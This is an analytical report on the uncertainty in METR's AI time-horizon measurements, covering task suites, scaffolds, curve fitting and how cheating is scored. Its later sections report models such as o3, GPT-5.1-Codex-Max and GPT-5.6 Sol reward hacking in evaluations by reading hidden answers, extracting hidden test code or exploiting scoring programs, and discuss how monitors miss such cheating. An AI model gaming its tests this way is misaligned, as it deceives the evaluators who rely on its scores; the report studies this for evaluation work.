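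Goel also points out that the subjects of the HCAST tasks are public. If a developer trained a model on similar problems, for whatever reason, the model could solve one or two more of the 14 tasks, which would noticeably lengthen its time horizon.

The count of 14 somewhat overstates the problem, because the logistic fit uses results from the whole suite. One commenter under Goel's post estimated horizons with a local regression, which uses only tasks of similar length. This made the intervals somewhat wider but left the overall trend much the same. Part of the precision METR reports therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and if that shape is wrong, the intervals are too narrow.

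METR largely accepts the criticism. One of the 2025 paper's authors replied to Goel that the limited number and distribution of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate the measure. The paper was meant to show a trend over several orders of magnitude, and METR did only as much work as that required, because writing tasks and timing people on them is very expensive. This is a good defence of the trend, but not of the estimates for individual models.

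The obvious remedy is to write more long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, asks why METR hadn't done so. It points out that 82 of the 228 tasks in the newer suite take people less than four minutes. These short tasks provide almost no information about Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeds 94% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes to an hour. Lawrence Chan of METR replied that METR was working on longer tasks but money alone wouldn't solve the problem. A set it had developed with Epoch AI was less representative than the existing tasks, and models could already do part of it before it was finished.

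### Errors that all models share

The same LessWrong post objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet is obviously more capable. Chan replied that the differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, and that METR needs a better way to present this.

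Adding a second model to the toy suite illustrates his point. It matches the first model except that it succeeds in all six runs at the four-hour task. Its horizon is 10.3 hours when each task appears once, and 5.1 hours when the 16-hour task appears twice and the one-hour task is missing. In both draws, that is about 2.3 times the first model's horizon (author's arithmetic). The two models' ranges still overlap, because the first model reaches 5.8 hours in a luckier draw. But the draw moves both horizons together, so it barely affects which model is ahead.

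In METR's data, too, tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models, and different models tend to fail the same ones. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between different models' success rates on the tasks. Some of that correlation arises because every model does better on short tasks, but 0.38 remained after they adjusted for task length. A suite that happens to contain unusually hard tasks therefore makes all models look worse.

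As a check in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR removed seven tasks that it considered faulty. The model's horizon rose by about 28%, to three hours and 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same percentage. These tasks had made both estimates too short without affecting the comparison between the models.

METR resamples tasks separately for each model, so readers can't derive a paired comparison of two models from the published intervals. A paired comparison would use the same resampled tasks for both models and calculate the ratio of their horizons each time. Another option is to compare results task by task, as METR did for o3 on two evaluation platforms. Its horizons were 94 minutes (49 to 171) on one and 78 minutes (39 to 150) on the other. These intervals overlap almost completely, but the paired test found that o3 did significantly better on one platform.

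Pairing removes only the part of the error that the models share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's horizon is more than three times GPT-4's, and chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Chance could more easily explain the 18% gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR describes the errors in relative comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

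### What the intervals leave out

The bootstrap resamples only the tasks and runs that METR already has. The human completion times, the kind of task, the scaffold and the scoring rules stay fixed.

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. Random errors in these times tend to exaggerate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too long. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates this effect in two ways. Capping every task at eight hours shortens recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. The other method adds more random errors to the task times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to what it would be if the times had no errors. This reduces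 Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 38 minutes.

The extrapolation is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the model's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, also treats the human times as known, so its author warns that its intervals are too narrow.

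The estimates also depend on how METR averages the human times. According to METR, using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the average time by about 25%. This would make the horizons longer, as would counting failed human attempts.

The bootstrap estimates how much a horizon would vary with other tasks drawn from the same pool, but not with tasks from a different pool. About 15% of the January 2026 suite is public. When METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, which is entirely public. On one RE-Bench task, training a small chatbot, the success rate had risen from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

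Such a jump could mean that the model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The model also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a program or model. More likely, a handful of tasks suited this model, and that was enough to add several hours to its horizon.

METR also tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's programming scaffold, and got a preliminary horizon of less than an hour. That is below the 75-minute lower end of the published interval, although the tasks were not exactly the same. Counting successful cheating as success would have raised the published estimate to three hours and 50 minutes. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so its interval doesn't account for changes in the scaffold or the scoring.

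### The correction of March 3, 2026

Until March 3, 2026, METR did not fit its curves by maximum likelihood alone. Its code also included a penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularization. METR describes the quantity it maximized as proportional to

$$C \cdot (\text{weighted log-likelihood}) - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting *β*² from it penalizes steep slopes, so the fitted curves were slightly too flat.

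The effect on the 50% horizon depends on how strong the model is. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and the curve has to pass through that point, the 50% horizon is 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 7.2 hours with a flatter slope of 0.7. For a weak model that succeeds at only 20% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from about 11 minutes to eight (author's arithmetic). METR found this pattern in its own data, where the penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models, shortened those of weak ones and had less effect on those in between. The penalty had also generally made the 80% horizons too short.

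Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 17%, from 14 hours and 30 minutes to 11 hours and 59 minutes. On the newer suite, Claude Opus 4.5's fell by about 8% (author's arithmetic), from 320 minutes (about 5.3 hours) to about 4.9 hours. METR's 2025 estimates also contain the error, but it affects earlier models' 50% horizons less.

The correction is small compared with the intervals. Kwa and colleagues had varied the strength of the penalty in 2025 and found that the trend was not sensitive to it. The penalty became important for individual estimates once the best models' horizons were longer than most of the tasks, because small changes in slope then move the 50% point a long way.

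### Other curves

The logistic curve has a similar problem because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which models occasionally fail. A single failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 3.0 where it predicts 95% (author's arithmetic). Such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon.

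As a demonstration, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Only Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because it was the closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

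METR also tried about ten alternative methods. Some capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% or used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks. Others used no particular formula and averaged success rates on tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

METR tested how well different curves predict results by repeatedly leaving out one task family, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, though several others came close. This suggests that the suite has too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each model reliably.

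The reanalysis that treats human times as known argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and hard tasks lower the horizon more than easy ones raise it. That is difficult to reconcile with the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If the true value were six or seven minutes, we would expect the model to succeed on less than 80% of tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour, but it succeeded on 94%. The criticism may be more relevant to work that varies more in difficulty than METR's tasks do.

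The next table shows how much the choice of analysis alone can change Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. From the third row on, each change applies to the corrected fit. The author calculated the fixed-slope figure from METR's published percentages.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published in February 2026 | 14 h 30 min |
| After the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
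| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

METR finds that reasonable choices generally produce estimates within the intervals, and it still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the interval for a model as strong as Claude Opus 4.6 extends much further up than down, while most of the alternatives METR tried shorten the horizon. The model's true horizon on tasks like these is therefore more likely to be below 12 hours than above.

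## The same models measured again with other tasks and other agent software

The bootstrap estimates how much a model's horizon would have changed if METR had picked other tasks. In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks and the software that runs its evaluations, and measured 14 models again. In February it compared its own scaffolds with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic make for programmers. Several models therefore have two or more estimates, made under different conditions. The models had not changed, so differences between a model's estimates must come from the tasks, the software or chance.

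### New tasks

The revision expanded the task suite from 170 tasks (TH1) to 228 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The added tasks all come from HCAST, and METR had left them out of the 2025 paper but they later passed its quality checks. Of the changed tasks, 27 have a new definition, 13 have a new human completion time and 13 have both. METR usually removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, a model could easily cheat on it, or the scoring program made mistakes.

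The suite changed more than these totals suggest. It still contains the 66 SWAA tasks, which take a person seconds and have little effect on the estimate for a model with a horizon of hours. If METR altered none of those, only 36 of the other 162 tasks are unchanged (author's arithmetic). METR says the two suites overlap substantially, which is fair if a task with a corrected description counts as the same task.

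METR did not make new estimates for 19 of the models that had a TH1 estimate. Some were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a very different scaffold (GPT-2, for example), and some had been far behind the best models when they came out. The table compares seven of the 14 models that METR ran again, with 95% intervals in brackets. All the figures predate the March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons.

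| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
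| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The seven models rank in the same order on both suites. Six of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals, and the estimate for GPT-4 1106 lies just below its old interval. This overlap is only mildly reassuring, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks. METR kept much of the old set, so the estimates should have stayed well inside.

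The seven changes in the last column range from −57% to +55%, which counts against the argument that luck in the choice of tasks affects all models alike and so cancels out when one compares them. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. GPT-5's lead over o3 grew from 1.5 times to 1.8 times. GPT-4 1106's horizon was 57% longer than the earlier version's, and now the two are practically equal (author's arithmetic). Comparisons between models this far apart therefore seem reliable for their order but not for the size of the gap.

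METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. That is plausible, but uniformly easier or harder tasks would have moved every model's estimate in the same direction. Instead, the estimates fell for weak models and rose for strong ones. Relative to human completion times, the short tasks seem to have become harder for models and the long tasks easier. This widens the gap between weak and strong models' time horizons, which makes the doubling time shorter on the new suite.

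#### Why the GPT-4 estimates fell so far

The 57% drop may reflect only a small difference in performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. Instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, he fitted a spline, which is a flexible curve. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to a straight line. A model can therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

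Where a model's success rate changes little with task length, a small change in that rate can move the estimated horizon a lot. Suppose a model succeeds at 55% of two-minute tasks and 45% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls evenly on a logarithmic scale in between. It crosses 50% at about 7.7 minutes. If slightly stricter tasks lower its success rate by three percentage points at every length, it crosses 50% at about 3.4 minutes, less than half the original horizon. The effect on METR's estimates is weaker because its logistic curve is fitted to results at all task lengths and would not follow a plateau this closely. But both GPT-4 versions had horizons inside the flat range. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, in a range where the time humans need does separate easy tasks from hard ones, so its 55% increase is the more important change.

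#### GPT-5 on two scales

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 76 minutes although the model had not changed. That is far more than the 25-minute lead METR first reported for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over GPT-5. METR's January table has no TH1.1 estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and someone who compared its old figure of 173 minutes with GPT-5's new 214 would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's later model was worse. The same mistake is possible with the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026, so a horizon needs to be reported with the name of its task suite.

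#### New human times

METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in the larger suite, compared with six of the 14 in the old one, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% (author's arithmetic). The bootstrap treats even estimated times as exact, so it overstates the precision gained from the added tasks. ErnestScribbler calculated that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the larger suite was nearly saturated by then.

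The revision also changed the recorded human times of 26 existing tasks, which can change a model's horizon even if its performance stays the same. In the four-task toy suite, the model had a horizon of 4.4 hours. If METR corrected the four-hour task's time to six hours, the same results would give a horizon of 5.2 hours (author's arithmetic). Such corrections improve the estimate, but they also mean that part of the difference between the two suites' results comes from the changed task times rather than the models' abilities.

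### Seven faulty tasks

METR had tried a much smaller change to its task set in November 2025, while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read failed runs to check whether the model or the task had caused the failure. Many failures looked genuine, but others occurred because the task was ambiguously worded or required something METR's agent could not do. When METR dropped seven such tasks and refitted the curve, the horizon rose from two hours and 42 minutes to three hours and 28 minutes.

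METR itself calls this "a highly biased procedure", because it examined only failures. A faulty task can also produce false successes, for instance if its scoring program accepts wrong answers, and reading failed runs doesn't reveal those. The toy suite shows how large the bias can be. The model there always solves the 15-minute and one-hour tasks, solves the four-hour task half the time and never solves the 16-hour task. Suppose the 16-hour task is impossible as written and the one-hour task accepts wrong answers. A reviewer who reads only failures drops the 16-hour task, which raises the horizon from 4.4 to about 7.5 hours. A reviewer who also reads successes drops both tasks and gets 4.9 hours (author's arithmetic). The first reviewer's estimate is further from the correct 4.9 hours than the original 4.4 was.

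Three hours and 28 minutes is not a corrected version of METR's estimate, and METR was right to keep the original as its main figure.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed an equal rise, but they are similar in strength, and one shouldn't expect the same of models further apart. METR also calculated a horizon for a hypothetical composite agent, which is given the best result any real agent achieved on each task. Its horizon is about ten hours on the full suite and 15 hours and 35 minutes without the seven tasks, an increase of 56% (author's arithmetic). METR warns that the composite is far too good, because it includes each agent's luckiest results and perhaps some successful cheating. Still, removing the tasks had twice as large an effect on the composite as on GPT-5. A stronger agent fails fewer tasks, and a larger share of its failures are caused by faults in the tasks themselves.

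The January revision was less one-sided. METR repaired or removed both tasks that were too easy to cheat on and tasks with confusing descriptions, and the two kinds of repair push the estimates in opposite directions. METR has not said how many of the seven tasks it repaired in January. If it repaired all seven, those repairs could explain about half of GPT-5's 55% increase.

### From Vivaria to Inspect

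METR built Vivaria, its old evaluation system, in 2023. In January 2026 it switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute that many other evaluators use. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), it had mostly used two scaffolds in Vivaria, Triframe and a simple one called Modular. In Inspect it uses Triframe and ReAct, which is very similar but not identical to Modular.

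To find out how much this mattered, METR ran five models on the old TH1 tasks in both systems. The author calculated the last column.

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
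| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

These differences are large for a change that leaves both the model and the tasks alone. In Vivaria, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's, and in Inspect it is 2.1 times. Because the intervals mostly reflect the choice of tasks, METR used a paired t-test to find out whether such differences are real. For each task it subtracted the model's success rate in Inspect from its success rate in Vivaria, and then compared the average of these differences with their spread:

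$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *d̄* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of tasks. If the two systems were equally good for the model, *t* would lie between about −2 and 2 in 95% of cases.

Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that they are somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of its instructions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because five tests at this significance level would produce two or more false positives only about 2% of the time (author's arithmetic).

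Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase was not significant, although in relative terms it was twice the size of o3's decrease. This is less strange than it looks, because a horizon can move a long way on very few successes. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly along the logarithmic time scale. Lengthening the horizon by some factor then slides the whole curve to the right, and the expected number of successes grows by the number of tasks in a stretch of that width. Shashwat Goel counted 14 tasks between one and four hours in the old suite, a stretch with a width of ln 4. Going from 122 to 164 minutes therefore takes

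$$14 \times \frac{\ln(164/122)}{\ln 4} \approx 3$$

more successful tasks (author's arithmetic, which ignores METR's weights for task families). Three tasks out of 170 raise the average success rate by less than two percentage points. A t-test on average success rates can easily miss that, and an unusually good or bad set of runs can produce it. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's extra 42 minutes may be luck.

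METR also tested each task for a difference between Vivaria and Inspect across the five models. Vivaria had the higher success rate on 51 tasks and Inspect on 31, an imbalance METR attributes to GPT-4o and o3. Only three tasks differed significantly. Chance alone would produce eight or nine in 170 ordinary tests at the 5% level, though METR's test was more conservative. METR examined the tasks with the largest differences and found nothing systematic. On the new tasks, the two systems gave nearly the same results for all three models that METR ran in both. Perhaps METR had repaired or removed some of the tasks that suited Vivaria.

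### Codex, Claude Code and METR's own scaffolds

Programmers mostly use these models through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are scaffolds in METR's sense. The companies that make these products have put a lot of work into them and tuned them to their own models. METR has not tuned its scaffolds to any developer's models, although it first wrote Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview. Many readers of METR's chart have suspected that METR's plain scaffolds hold the models back.

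In METR's first published figure for a commercial scaffold, however, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much worse. Its preliminary horizon in Codex, from November 2025, was less than an hour, at least 63% below the one in METR's own scaffold (author's arithmetic). No change of tasks or platform has made as large a difference. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which shortens the record of a long run so that the model can keep working when its context fills up. The model did better in this scaffold than in Codex, but still worse than in METR's own. METR suspects that Codex suits somewhat different ways of working, and it had spent much less time improving the compaction scaffold than its main one. The tasks in both tests also differed slightly from those in the main evaluation.

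The Codex result seems too low. A horizon of under an hour would put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it is a programming model from the company that makes Codex and should do at least reasonably well with that software. METR's next comparison also suggests that the set-up may have been part of the cause.

In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in newer versions of Codex, this time on the TH1.1 tasks. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of action and result. At every step, Triframe first has a copy of the model give advice, then proposes several actions and rates them. Codex is also a simple loop, but with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is a loop that can start more copies of the model to plan or to search the code.

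Both commercial products also give the model much longer instructions, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

For each resample of the tasks and runs, METR checked which scaffold gave the longer horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold but isn't statistically significant. By the usual standard, Codex would have to win in fewer than 2.5%. The even split makes it unlikely that Claude Code has a large advantage over ReAct, but these results don't prove that the scaffolds are equally good.

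METR looked for technical problems by reading runs in which a commercial scaffold had done much worse than its own. It found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs. Like the check for faulty tasks, this review was one-sided, but here the bias favoured Claude Code and Codex, and they still did no better than METR's own scaffold. If METR missed similar problems in November, its figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be too low.

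The transcripts suggest why tools that work well for programmers give no advantage on METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report offering to do further work on request, although there was no user to read it. In one run in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 made a plan with four steps, noticed at the fourth that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a few queries to a function, it used most of them in an automatic script that never printed the answers. Programmers use these products interactively and would often catch such mistakes, but nobody supervises the agent during METR's tasks.

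*You're gonna need a bigger boat* overlooked these tests, and its author later called the result "really surprising". It is surprising, but it covers only two models. METR's earlier trials of Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, showed no major improvement either. But METR says that its connections to both products are still rough, and that better instructions, such as not to give up early, might help moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version that OpenAI adapted for programming. The METR researcher who ran the tests doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice the horizon of GPT-5. That limit is generous, since GPT-5's own horizon on these tasks is less than twice o3's.

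In preliminary tests of METR's scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. METR therefore uses practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, and now lists Claude Code and Codex among the candidates. This is fairer than using one scaffold for every model, because a scaffold that suits one model may handicap another. But it means that a published horizon describes a model running in the best scaffold METR tried for it, and someone may find a better scaffold later.

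### Token budgets

The token budget is the easiest of these conditions to check, because METR can recalculate the horizon at smaller budgets from runs it already has. It did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which improved little when its budget rose from five million tokens to the full 32 million.

The calculation may understate what a model can do with a small token budget. METR's scaffolds show the model how much of its budget remains, so a model given only five million tokens might work faster and submit its answer sooner. The curve can also jump just before the limit, because the scaffold prompts the model to submit when it is about to run out of tokens. METR warns against comparing different models' token use on the same chart, since their interfaces and scaffolds differ.

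METR avoided these problems for Claude Opus 4.5 by rerunning it with a larger token budget. The model first had eight million tokens per attempt in Claude Code, and its curve had not clearly levelled off by the end of that budget. When METR raised the budget to 32 million, the preliminary horizon barely changed. This result covers only one model in one scaffold, but it agrees with the calculation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The large differences between the budgets METR has given models therefore probably matter little.

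### Separating the tasks from the software

METR changed the tasks and the platform together, so the differences between old and new horizons in the first table reflect both changes. METR has also run three models with the old tasks on the new platform and the new tasks on the old platform. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
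|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon shows no change that needs explaining. For o3, the new tasks lengthen the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect (author's arithmetic), so the effect of the tasks depends on the platform. Changing only the tasks shortens GPT-4o's horizon by about a third, as does changing only the platform, but changing both shortens it by less than half. A change like this can't be divided into a share for the tasks and a share for the software.

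METR attributes the changes in its revised estimates mainly to the tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little to the platform. Results for two other models support this. METR ran GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks in Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect did not contribute to the 35% drop in its estimate. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell 7% when only the platform changed, then rose 19% with the new tasks (author's arithmetic). GPT-4o is the exception, so METR's explanation is a sound summary across many models but can't safely be applied to a single model.

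GPT-5 had the largest increase, from 138 minutes on the old tasks in Vivaria to 214 on the new tasks in Inspect. METR has published only these two figures, so nobody can separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the platform and chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 34% from the platform and chance alone. If GPT-5 gained as much from them, the new tasks raised its estimate by only about 16% (author's arithmetic). If it reacted to the platform as o3 did, the new tasks raised it by 87%. The new tasks were probably the main cause, as METR believes, but that conclusion is based on other models' results.

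Changing the scaffold has produced the largest single difference, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex. METR's published estimates are partly protected from such differences because METR tests scaffolds beforehand and discards the bad ones. It can't do the same with tasks, because each suite defines a slightly different quantity and no practice set would show which suite gives the right horizon. For the estimates on METR's chart, the choice of tasks therefore matters most.

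These comparisons measure the effect of chance least well, because in none of them did METR run the same model twice on the same tasks with the same software and compare the two horizons. Such a repeat would show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34% is unusual, and it would take about a thousand runs.

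## How the scoring of cheating changes the estimate

The estimate for the same model, tasks and software can change depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. For example, a model may find a hidden answer or alter the program that scores its work.

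METR's standard rule is to re-score a run as a failure if the model unambiguously cheated and the cheating made the run look successful. Re-scoring shortened the estimated horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about an hour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, the estimate was about 11 hours under the standard rule and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

### How METR finds cheating

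Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and METR's staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide which to re-score, according to METR.

METR used a cruder method for o3, as its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes. On RE-Bench, staff looked for suspiciously high scores. When they found cheating in a group of tasks, they read all of o3's runs on those tasks and found many more attempts, including failed ones. On HCAST, an honest solution can also get the maximum score, so METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the runs and report suspected cheating. Both approaches produced many false alarms.

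METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found two cases of cheating, the AI monitor alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one. If the methods miss cases independently of each other, this overlap suggests about six cases in all, one of which neither method found (author's arithmetic). The misses probably aren't independent, because subtle cheating is hard for both methods to detect. METR says it may have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

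For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor based on GPT-5, which caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models. The monitor probably catches a smaller share of all cheating, since the known examples are those that someone had already found.

Even a careful reader can't always tell what counts as cheating. In one RE-Bench task, models are allowed only a few basic operations, but they often use forbidden ones and score very well. METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instruction, so it left this task out of its count for o3. In another task, models often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts as cheating, although they could not have helped the models.

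### From o3 to GPT-5.4

METR detected cheating in 0.7% of HCAST runs by an early version of o3. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or roughly 30% of runs (author's arithmetic), and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. This is possibly because RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring program, which makes the program easier to exploit and may even prompt the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them. Re-scoring probably changed o3's horizon only a little, because most tasks come from HCAST.

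The effect was larger for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 HCAST and RE-Bench runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Marking those 14 runs as failures reduced the estimate from about three hours and 48 minutes to about two hours and 45 minutes, and the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six. (METR also gives these estimates as 3 h 50 min and 2 h 42 min.)

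These runs made up only 4% of the total, but counting them as successes would lengthen the horizon by 38%. With about four runs per task, 14 successful runs equal three and a half solved tasks. The old suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, so solving one more lengthens the horizon by roughly 10%. Three and a half more would therefore add about 40% by this report's calculation, close to the increase METR found.

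Counting the cheating as success and dropping the seven faulty tasks would give a horizon of about five hours and 15 minutes, with an interval from two to 17.4 hours. That is almost twice the published estimate, but METR still considered it far from concerning. It believed even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. METR could therefore reach its conclusion about risk without deciding which scoring rule was right.

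The gap seems to have been wider for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its dashboard in April 2026. Smith, in an AI-generated article on gentic.news, reports a horizon of about 5.7 hours under the standard rule and about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. Smith relies on an unnamed observer and wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, so these figures are less certain than those METR published for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

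### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safety restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. METR began its usual evaluation on the TH1.1 suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in ReAct, its simple scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

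METR calculated the 50% horizon under three scoring rules. The table compares the results with those for the two earlier models and shows 95% intervals in brackets where the sources include them. The author calculated the figures in the last column.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs dropped | Cheating counts as success | Success estimate divided by failure estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
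| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 45 min | – | 3 h 48 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (reported by Smith) | 5.7 h | – | 13 h | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5–40) | 71 h (13–11,400) | over 270 h | about 24 or more |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement of what the model can do. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

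Frequent cheating only partly explains the increase from 11.3 to 270 hours. The suite has few long tasks, so re-scoring a handful of runs can determine where a strong model's curve crosses 50%. The longest task takes a person 30 hours, and on a logarithmic scale more than two thirds of the increase lies above that length (author's arithmetic). Most of the increase therefore comes from extending the curve to task lengths on which the model was not tested.

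Transformer also notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. This ranking depends on the standard rule.

The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate is misleading too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval ends at 40 hours, which makes its horizon look better known than Claude Opus 4.6's. But some of the failures that lower GPT-5.6 Sol's upper bound are runs that METR re-scored, and nobody knows whether the model could have solved those tasks without cheating. The bootstrap treats these runs as ordinary failures, so the interval leaves out the largest uncertainty about this model.

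### What each rule assumes

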